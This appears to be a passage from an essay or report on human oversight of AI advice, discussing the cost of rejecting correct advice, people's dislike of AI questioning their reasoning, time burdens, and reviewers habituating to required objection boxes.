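If 80 percent of the advice is right, as it was in the experiment, accepting wrong advice must be at least 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If 95 percent is right, it must be about 12 times as harmful, and if 50 percent is right, only about 0.6 times. The numbers would differ for other designs, and the food experiment suggests a better tradeoff. But the pattern is general, because the better the AI becomes, the more good advice a cautious reviewer will reject for each error she catches.

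Even when forcing people to think helps, their dislike of it is a practical problem. Of the 102 people who gave a usable opinion after the AI had questioned their reasons, 75 would have preferred a direct recommendation. Some complained of too much information, and others said the questions made them doubt their answers. People who were questioned also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who got recommendations did (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3). Officials who feel this way may find reasons not to use the software.

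Time matters less for a single large decision. The consequences of a licensing law justify an extra hour of thought, but an extra hour per license would be a heavy burden for the office that later decides on hundreds of them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strictest forms of forcing for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision most. The AI's own uncertainty could help pick out those cases, though the office would then miss the errors the AI makes confidently.

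Reviewers also form habits with frequent use. Participants saw each design on a dozen meals, ten houses or five writing tasks, which is too few to show what happens after months of daily use. Vance and colleagues (2018) studied how people tune out security warnings they see repeatedly, and reviewers could come to tune out a required objection box in the same way. By her fiftieth map, an official may have a stock sentence about implementation risk that fits any proposal. She could also ask a chatbot to write the objection, which would fill the box without requiring any thought.

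An office could test whether the forcing step still makes reviewers think by occasionally giving them a map with a planted fault. If they keep filling in the boxes but stop finding the faults, they are completing the step without examining the argument.
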